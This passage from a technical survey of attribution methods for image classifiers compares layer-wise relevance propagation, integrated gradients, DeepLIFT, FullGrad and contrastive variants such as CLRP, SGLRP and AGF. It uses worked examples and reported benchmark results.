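(LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients between a reference input and the image.)

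The faithfulness column is hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, yet two entries do. The printed formula for sparseness doesn't match the reported values either. It is never below 1 and grows as a map spreads out, but the reported values are all below 1 and a higher value is supposed to mean a more concentrated map. Even if the reported scores are correct, the table doesn't support the claim that the tuned alpha-beta rule beat every baseline on every measure, because LIME scored higher on faithfulness, though with a standard deviation of 2.07. Even after being tuned for faithfulness, the epsilon rule scored lower on that measure than untuned LRP-0.

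*EVO-LRP* also lacks a comparison with a hand-made mixture of rules like that of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which would matter most to a user. The search could have found its own mixture, but choosing both the type of rule and its setting for each layer proved hard to tune and took a lot of computation. The most useful result may be that maps tuned for sparseness traced the outlines of objects, while maps tuned for faithfulness or low sensitivity covered broad areas. All of these maps come from the same network and the same alpha-beta rule, whose constraint $\alpha - \beta = 1$ is meant to conserve relevance at any setting. So whether an LRP map looks narrow or wide depends partly on a number that the user or an algorithm picked.

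### How large the shares can become

Binder and colleagues, who presented their work at the CVPR conference on computer vision in June 2026, asked how far relevance values can spread while their sum stays fixed. Start with a relevance of 1 at the output. If $\beta = 0$, no share is ever negative, so every share in every layer lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta > 0$, positive and negative shares can grow together and still add up to 1. For a network of $n$ layers, the bound on the range from the lowest to the highest value is

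$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and 16 layers, this is about 3.2 billion. Real maps presumably stay far below that, but the formula shows that a fixed total does little to limit individual values once negative relevance is allowed.

Neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights, while the corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the weight norms of all layers. Binder and colleagues conclude that an average of LRP maps over altered copies of an image, as in SmoothGrad, should settle down faster than an average of gradients. In both cases the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, and only the constant in front differs. (They also use the independence from the weights' size to explain why LRP maps change little when someone randomises the upper layers.)

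They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the maps of two sets of altered copies and measured the distance between the two averages. In a ResNet-50 with added noise, the distance for the squared gradient was 434 to 463 times that for LRP with $\beta = 0$. Most of this difference arises because gradient values are larger. When they rescaled every average map to the same length, the ratios became much smaller. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* lists the rescaled ratios in the supplement to its conference version, and these are for ResNet-50 with 50 copies per set. A value above 1 means the LRP average was steadier.

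| LRP rule | Against squared gradient, noise | Against squared gradient, colour changes | Against gradient × input, noise | Against gradient × input, colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| $\gamma = 1000$ | 1.1 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

Both alpha-beta settings have a substantial advantage over gradient times input. Their advantage over the squared gradient is small with noise and becomes a disadvantage when $\beta = 1$. A steady map also isn't necessarily correct, since a method that produced the same map for every image would easily score best in this comparison.

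The last row is unexpected because the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1000$ gives practically the same shares as $\beta = 0$ for the unit with contributions 6, 3 and −4, yet colour changes affect the two rules very differently. Binder and colleagues note that the denominator of the gamma rule can approach zero if $\gamma$ is too small for the negative contributions. For example, a unit might receive 0.01 and −10 and be active only because of a bias of 12. With $\gamma = 1000$, the two terms in the denominator are 10.01 and −10, which add up to 0.01. A relevance of 1 is then split into 1,001 and −1,000. These still sum to exactly 1, but they would dominate the heatmap. A few such units could explain the last row. A variant that adjusts $\gamma$ automatically brings the ratios against the squared gradient back to 1.1 and 2.0.

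In the supplement, Binder and colleagues also tested how the settings affect faithfulness by removing the highest-ranked parts of the image first. The ranking got worse if $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low, in a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a Swin transformer. In their example for the Swin transformer, $\gamma = 10$ is too low and $\gamma = 1000$ is suitable. Except at the troublesome units, such a high value almost eliminates the negative contributions. This counts in favour of the rules that keep only positive evidence, even though they fail on $S = h_1 - h_2$, where dropping the negative term gave credit to an input with no effect on the score.

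## Contributions measured from a reference input

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score itself. Two methods from 2017 instead divide the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for a second input, such as a black image, which serves as the reference or baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT. Write $x$ for the photograph, $x'$ for the baseline and $R_i$ for the contribution of input $i$. Both methods aim to satisfy completeness:

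$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. The contributions then add up to roughly the class score, as they do under conservation.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, has a hidden baseline. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, it estimates how much the score changed on the way from an all-zero input, assuming that the slope at the photograph holds all the way back to zero. The saturated function

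$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

breaks this assumption. It is flat at (1, 1), so gradient times input gives both inputs zero and leaves the rise from 0 to 1 unexplained.

Thresholds cause a different error. For a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the output at $x = 9.9$ is 0, and gradient times input assigns 0 to $x$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but the method assigns 10.1 to $x$ and −10 to the bias.

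Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the photograph with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the saturated function, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - 2\alpha)$. Both derivatives are 1 while $\alpha$ is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so their average is ½. Multiplying by the change in each input, which is 1, gives

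$$R_1 = R_2 = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

The contributions add up to 1, the full change in $f$.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total. Completeness is a useful test of the arithmetic here, though every method that satisfies it would pass.

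### DeepLIFT's single backward pass

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the baseline and once on the photograph and records how much each unit changed. Its Rescale rule then works backward like the chain rule, but at each nonlinearity it uses the ratio of the two changes, output over input, instead of the derivative. Here are the steps for the saturated function:

| | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Change |
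|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $f = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative of the ReLU at (1, 1) is 0, but the ratio of changes is −1/−2 = ½. The step from $h$ to $f$ has a weight of −1, and so does the step from each input to $z$. The contribution of each input is therefore

$$(-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) \times 1 = 0.5,$$

the same as with integrated gradients, but from one backward pass instead of dozens. The threshold problem also disappears. With a baseline of 0, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ assigns 0.1 to $x$ at $x = 10.1$, exactly its output.

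Contributions calculated by chaining such ratios can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ are equal for all inputs. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only gradients of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues treat "implementation invariance", meaning that equal functions get equal attributions, as a basic requirement. The Rescale rule and LRP both fail it.

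It is less clear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels chosen by each method. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on these images. On simulated DNA sequences, however, gradient times input scored weak matches to the network's learned patterns too highly, as expected from the threshold example.

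They also suggest subtracting from each pixel's contribution to "dog" its average contribution to all classes. This helps with an older problem, which is that adding the same function of the image to every class score alters the contributions but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction cancels the added function. The map then shows how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the "dog" score and the average score, which is closer to what determines the probability.

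### Where gradients and relevance propagation coincide

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed that three of these methods differ only in the factor they use at each nonlinearity $\sigma$. Like the gradient, each method multiplies weights along the paths from output to input. The pre-activation is $z$ at the photograph and $\bar{z}$ at the baseline.

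| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\dfrac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, just like the derivative. So the epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small and that each bias keeps its own share of the relevance.

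The equivalence with DeepLIFT requires a zero baseline, a network without additive biases, and nonlinearities that map 0 to 0, as ReLU and tanh do. Every unit is then at zero for the baseline, so the third factor in the table becomes the second. In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore produce the same map if the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients also produces this map, because multiplying an image by a positive number switches no unit on or off in such a network, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero.

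The conditions exclude real cases. The saturated function has biases, and the epsilon rule gives its two inputs 0 and 0, while the Rescale rule gives them 0.5 and 0.5. A sigmoid maps 0 to ½, and at a pre-activation of 0.1 its derivative is 0.25 but the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ is 5.25. In networks with activations of this kind, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated its values on a few inputs and produced no meaningful map. The result also does not cover the alpha-beta and gamma rules.

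Gradient methods and conserving methods are hard to separate into two opposed families, because gradient times input belongs to both. When the epsilon rule coincides with gradient times input, the LRP map contains all the speckle of the gradient, multiplied by the image. The distinction between sensitivity and contribution still holds, and Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution.

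Completeness fixes only the sum of all the inputs' contributions, but a user often wants to know about some of them. In the saturated function at (1, 1), removing either input alone changes nothing, so contributions that correctly predicted these removals would both be 0 and couldn't add up to 1, as completeness requires. Ancona and colleagues prove that neither integrated gradients nor any method in the table predicts the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all of these methods were also poor at predicting whether an input raised or lowered the score.

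### FullGrad and the missing bias terms

Gradient times input fails to add up to the score because biases contribute too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep these terms. For a ReLU network with biases $b_k$,

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_k}.$$

This is exact and needs no baseline. The saturated function has two constants that act as biases, the 1 inside the maximum and the 1 outside it. At (1, 1), both inputs get 0, the inner constant gets 0 because its unit is off, and the outer constant gets 1. The total is again correct, but it comes entirely from a constant, so it doesn't show which input mattered.

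The bias terms are more informative in a convolutional network. A filter adds the same bias at every location of its feature map, but the derivative differs from place to place, so each filter yields its own small map. Batch normalisation also adds constants, which Srinivas and Fleuret found are often much larger than the explicit biases. Their method, FullGrad, enlarges all these maps to the size of the photograph and adds them to the map of gradient times input.

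Before the addition, however, it takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. This discards both the signs and the relative sizes, so a filter whose bias terms hardly affect the score can look as bright as one whose terms dominate the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, adds that the practical version also leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers. These changes make the heatmap incomplete, even though the decomposition is complete.

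Srinivas and Fleuret developed the method because they had proved that no map with one number per input can, in general, both be complete and stay the same throughout a region where the network is linear. One might want the map to stay the same because the network applies the same linear function to every input there. The basic reason for the conflict is that a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, one number more than the map can hold.

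They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives these results:

| Input | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | (3, 1) |

Srinivas and Fleuret find it counterintuitive that $x_2$ gets the larger contribution at (1.5, 1.5), where the function is three times as sensitive to $x_1$. This result would be wrong as a statement about sensitivity at that point, but it is a reasonable account of how the score rose from 0 to 6, because the function is more sensitive to $x_2$ along the first two thirds of the path from the baseline.

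### The choice of path and baseline

If only one contribution map satisfied completeness and a few other reasonable conditions, it would have some claim to objectivity. Integrated gradients comes closest to this. It averages gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image, but averaging along any other path between them also gives a complete result. In the saturated function, raising $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives contributions of 1 and 0, while the opposite order gives 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

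Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results justify choosing integrated gradients only if one accepts the axioms. For the minimum of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change from baseline to actual value, assigns ½ to each input. DeepLIFT's alternative RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately, gives the same result as the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat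 subjective".

None of these axioms chooses the baseline, and the result can depend heavily on it. Here are the contributions from integrated gradients for the saturated function at (1, 1):

| Baseline | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is complete, since the sum always equals the rise in $f$ from that baseline.

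For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend because it shows no object. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that is black in the photograph gets exactly zero. If a network recognises a penguin by its black back, the map leaves the back blank, and a white baseline would do the same to the white belly. An image of random noise, which they note also contains no object, would give a different map again.

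*Feature Attribution from First Principles* points out that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Suppose a network gives every image a score of 5. No pixel affects the score, so each pixel's contribution should be 0, but completeness requires the contributions to add up to 5.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two methods that average over many baselines. Expected Gradients extends integrated gradients in this way, and DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT. The contributions then add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the average score for the baselines. A black pixel can now receive a contribution because most baselines are not black there, but the user still has to decide which images to average over. Shrikumar and colleagues sensibly advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, but this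 means that the answer depends on the user's question as well as on the network.

### Shifting the pixels without changing the predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much can depend on an arbitrary zero. They trained a network on MNIST with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images coded from −1 to 0, and changed only the biases of the first layer to compensate. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ a unit's weights, the new bias is

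$$b' = b - w^\top m, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^\top (x + m) + b' = w^\top x + b.$$

The two networks compute the same activations and the same scores for every digit. Their gradient maps and guided backpropagation results were also identical, but gradient times input differed. This method gives no contribution to a pixel coded as 0, which excludes the black background in the first coding and the digit's white strokes in the second. LRP with the proportional rule also changed, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, since zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Integrated gradients stayed the same when Kindermans and colleagues set the baseline to the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the images.

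That choice also failed when they added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift. They then added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and again adjusted the biases so that the predictions stayed the same. The cat appeared in the maps for gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from how the pixels vary across the data, was unaffected.

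The cat does limited damage to the case for integrated gradients, because adding the same drawing to the baseline leaves $x - x'$ and the map unchanged. This holds for any shift. The map changed because the rule for choosing the baseline, "all zeros" or "the darkest value", selected an image with a different meaning in the new coding. Gradient times input and LRP with the proportional rule cannot be corrected this way, since their baseline is fixed at zero. In most photograph classifiers, zero is the average colour, which few users would choose as a baseline.

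### What a complete map can't tell about nearby images

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues criticise completeness on different grounds. They ask whether a user can learn from a map how the score would respond to a change in one input near the image. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where "linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The theorem doesn't directly cover LRP, because LRP's relevance values add up to the score rather than to a difference from a baseline.

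The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

With a single input, completeness alone already produces the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1:

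| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Contribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4x$ up to 0.5, then $3 - 2x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $7x - 3$ up to 0.5, then $x$ | −3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The first two models have the same contribution, but raising the input would raise one score and lower the other. The first and third are identical near the input, yet their contributions are 1 and 4. What happens far away, near the baseline, can therefore hide or distort what happens close by. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any local behaviour with any contribution. It follows that for any test based on the contribution alone,

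$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours it has to tell apart (this "sensitivity" is the statistical one). A coin toss achieves equality.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the map predicted which way the output would change, or whether it would change much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. So the experiments don't show that gradient maps are a better guide for images. The theory favours the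 gradient only for changes small enough that the score is nearly linear.

The theorem also doesn't refute completeness as a way to divide a score. In the example, the contribution of 1 correctly equals the score's rise from the baseline in both of the first two models. People go wrong when they read it as a forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. For such questions, they recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. This method has a guarantee but can be slow. Under one set of assumptions about how fast the score can change, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether any of ten pixels matters with a detection rate above 90%.

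Later papers have added further impossibility results without disputing the proof. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rank them differently. This result applies to rankings, not to sums of contributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complex functions and offer little guidance on what to do instead. The impossibility result in *Sum-of-Parts* needs only very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and the paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. This would work for the saturated function, because a contribution of 1 for the pair and 0 for either input alone correctly predicts what happens when one or both are removed.

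## Why maps for different classes mark the same strong activations

When a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the network scores both classes, and a user can ask for a heatmap of either. The two heatmaps often look nearly the same, with both marking the dog. Gur and colleagues attribute this to saliency bias. They hypothesise that existing methods find what drives the top class, but that the strongest activations obscure the evidence for every other class. They also claim that this bias hindered all earlier attempts to explain more than the top decision, and that it is the underlying reason heatmaps fail in the literature.

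### A dog unit and a cat unit

Suppose the layer below the class scores has two units, one that responds to the dog in the photograph and one that responds to the cat. The dog unit has an activation of 8. The cat unit has an activation of 1, perhaps because the cat is small and half hidden.

| | Dog unit | Cat unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 1 | |
| Weight for "dog" | 1 | 0.25 | |
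| Weight for "cat" | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Contribution to "dog" | 8 | 0.25 | 8.25 |
| Contribution to "cat" | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gradient of the cat score is the row of cat weights, in which the cat unit's weight is four times the dog unit's. Multiplying each weight by its unit's activation gives 2 for the dog unit and 1 for the cat unit, so two thirds of the cat score is attributed to the dog unit. The bias therefore comes from multiplying by the activation.

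Conservation doesn't prevent this. All the contributions are positive, so the proportional rule, the gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ all give (2, 1). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also give (2, 1) if the baseline is zero. Of these methods, only the plain gradient favours the cat unit.

The values (2, 1) correctly describe the cat score, because switching off the dog unit lowers the score from 3 to 1, while switching off the cat unit lowers it only to 2. Dogs and cats both have fur and four legs, so a network may well count some of what it sees in a dog as evidence for a cat. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a similar ambiguity in tests on grids of photographs. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM sometimes marked other photographs if these had features consistent with the explained class. Without a ground truth, it was hard to tell whether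 the method was wrong or the network used those features.

A user who asks for the cat map probably wants to see the evidence for a cat that is not also evidence for a dog. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the questions "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?". Contribution maps answer the first, and several groups have modified them to answer the second.

### What a difference of two maps measures

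The basic remedy is to subtract the map of the competing class. The dog score is larger than the cat score, so its relevance first has to shrink to the same total. Multiplying (8, 0.25) by 3/8.25 gives (2.91, 0.09), and subtracting this from the cat's relevance gives

$$(2,\ 1) - (2.91,\ 0.09) = (-0.91,\ 0.91).$$

Now only the cat unit has a positive value. But the values add up to 0, so they no longer split the cat score among the units. The dog unit gets −0.91 although it raised that score by 2.

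The negative sign makes sense for the probability of "cat". If these are the only two classes, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.5%. Switching off the dog unit lowers the cat score to 1 and the dog score to 0.25, which raises the probability of "cat" to 68%. Switching off the cat unit instead halves the original 0.5%. The dog unit therefore raises the cat score but greatly lowers the probability of "cat".

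The rescaling also removes information about how far apart the two scores are. Suppose a third class, "wolf", has weights (2, 0.5), twice those of "dog". Its score is 16.5, compared with 8.25 for "dog", but after rescaling the two sets of relevance are identical, so their difference is zero everywhere and the map would be blank.

Rescaling can also create relevance where neither class has an advantage. Add a background unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 for both "dog" and "cat":

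| | Dog unit | Cat unit | Background unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "cat" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 9.25 |
| "Dog", rescaled to 4 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 4 |
| Difference | −1.46 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0 |

The background adds 1 to each score, so it doesn't affect which score is higher, yet after rescaling it looks like evidence for a cat. Subtracting the contributions without rescaling would give the background zero. Nam and Lee criticise contrastive maps for spreading positive or negative relevance into the background, and rescaling may be part of the cause.

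### Contrastive excitation backpropagation

Excitation backpropagation follows a random walk from the class score down to the pixels and moves only along positive weights. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives each output unit a virtual partner whose weights have the opposite sign, such as "non-elephant" for "elephant". A walk from "non-elephant" therefore begins along the weights that were negative for "elephant". After that first step, both walks follow the same rules. The method subtracts the "non-elephant" probabilities from the "elephant" probabilities, which largely cancel at a strongly activated unit if it attracts both walks. It then sets negative values to zero.

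This remedy has no effect in the two-unit example. "Cat" has no negative weights, so the walk from "non-cat" has no connections to follow, and the map still marks the dog twice as strongly as the cat. The last layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of units and weights of both signs, so "non-cat" normally has a map of its own.

In the pointing game, contrast raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 43.6% to 53.8% on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, many of which show several kinds of object. On a difficult subset of PASCAL VOC 2007, with small targets and at least one competing category, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 72.3%, compared with 61.9% for class activation mapping.

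Contrast made the maps worse at covering an object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error was 38.7% without contrast and 57.0% with it. They explain that the contrastive map usually marks only an object's most distinctive part. Using contrast to reduce the bias toward strong activations can therefore make a map narrower, so narrowness alone isn't a sign of that bias.

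The virtual partner was also tried with other methods. For a map of gradient sizes, the partner's map is identical, so the difference is zero. For class activation mapping, the partner's map is the negative of the original, so subtracting it only doubles every value and accuracy stays at 61.9%. The deconvnet's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 67.7% once both maps had the same total.

Conservation is useful here because it makes two maps comparable. The full method reached 72.3% accuracy on the difficult subset. Without the normalisation that makes the probabilities at each step add up to 1, accuracy fell to 41.6%. Normalising only the two finished maps before the subtraction gave 58.1%.

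### CLRP and SGLRP

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the $z^+$ rule, which passes on only positive contributions, in every layer after the first. For each photograph, the maps for the top three classes and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred were almost identical.

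Their contrastive version, CLRP, comes in two forms. CLRP2 uses a partner with negated weights, as in contrastive excitation backpropagation. CLRP1 compares the target with all the other classes. If there are $N$ classes and the target's score is $S_t$, it starts with

$$R_t = S_t, \qquad R_k = -\frac{S_t}{N-1} \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

With only two classes, this is the same subtraction as in the dog and cat example. CLRP1 then sets negative values to zero, which leaves (0, 0.91).

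In photographs with zebras and elephants, both forms marked only the animal in question. Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 by 9 patch around the highest value of each map for the correct class and measured how far the network's output for that class fell:

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
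| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On VGG-16, contrast hardly helped, and guided backpropagation did best even though its maps barely depend on the class. ImageNet labels usually name the most prominent object, so a method that always marks that object does well when the test uses only the correct class.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that CLRP1 penalises all other classes equally. With 1,000 classes, the dog in the photograph gets the same 1/999 of the penalty as a submarine that isn't there. Their method, SGLRP, starts instead with the derivatives of the target's softmax probability $p_t$ with respect to the scores:

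$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_k = -p_t\, p_k.$$

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 15%, "dog" 80% and the remaining 998 classes 5% in total. The positive starting value for "cat" is then 0.1275, and "dog" accounts for 0.12 of the penalty, or 94%. With only two classes, the method produces the same map as CLRP1, apart from a scale factor.

Iwana and colleagues tested whether the maps follow the class by explaining VGG-16's second most probable class for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They again covered the patch around each map's highest value. Covering the LRP patch raised the probability of the explained class, as covering a random patch did, which suggests that LRP's peak lay on the main object and that covering it removed evidence for a competing class. Covering the SGLRP patch lowered the probability most at every patch size, and covering the CLRP patch also lowered it more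 than covering the patch from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. SGLRP did poorly when the object filled the photograph or played only a small part in it, as with "chocolate sauce".

### Contrast from the softmax

Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to start any gradient-based explanation from the probability instead of the score. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t(1 - p_t)\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \ne t} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t}\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

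The bracket contains the gradient for the target minus a weighted average of the gradients for the other classes. The weights add up to 1, so adding the same function of the image to every score leaves the bracket unchanged. The difference is also not rescaled. For the cat in the two-unit example, multiplying the bracket by the activations gives (2 − 8, 1 − 0.25) = (−6, 0.75). These values add up to −5.25, the difference between the two scores.

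In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code. They used photographs of birds in which the second most probable class had a probability above 10%. Counting only the top two classes, the second class had an average probability of 0.288. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive values for that class. Its probability rose to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. Both versions blurred the same number of pixels, so the larger rise wasn't due to a larger visible area.

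They also used nine networks to alter the pixels of photographs slightly in the direction of each gradient. The ordinary gradient, meant to explain the class score, raised that score most, while the weighted gradient, meant to explain the probability, raised the probability and the accuracy most. The heatmaps' appearance was harder to reproduce because the original paper didn't describe how they were drawn and one of its equations contained errors.

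### Attribution guided factorization

Gur and colleagues wanted pixel-level maps that separate classes. Grad-CAM distinguished classes in their examples, but it works well only on late, coarse layers. On their main test, its score fell from 37.8 to 29.9 when they applied it four layers earlier and to 16.0 when they applied it eight layers earlier. Their method, attribution guided factorization (AGF), combines gradients and relevance at each layer.

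It starts by altering the class scores. If $t$ is the class to explain and $d$ is the largest distance of any score from $S_t$, the new score of class $k$ is

$$\tilde{S}_k = S_t \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_k - S_t}{d}\right)^2\right).$$

When the cat is the target, with a score of 3, the dog's score of 8.25 becomes $3 \times 0.61 \approx 1.82$. The cat now leads, and the softmax of the new scores gives it a probability of about three quarters. The formula works only when $S_t$ is positive, because a negative $S_t$ would put every other class above the target. The first relevance map is the activation times the gradient of this altered probability.

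From there two streams run back through the network. One is the ordinary gradient of the altered probability. The other is relevance, which AGF propagates in two ways. The first, $C$, divides relevance by the absolute size of activation times weight. The second, $A$, replaces every activation with 1 and divides by the absolute size of the weight alone. Take a unit with a relevance of 5, activations of 3, 3 and 2 below it and weights of 2, 1 and −2:

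| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ (absolute influence) | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| $A$ (activations ignored) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

$C$ is the split by absolute size that Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample. Here it is one ingredient among several.

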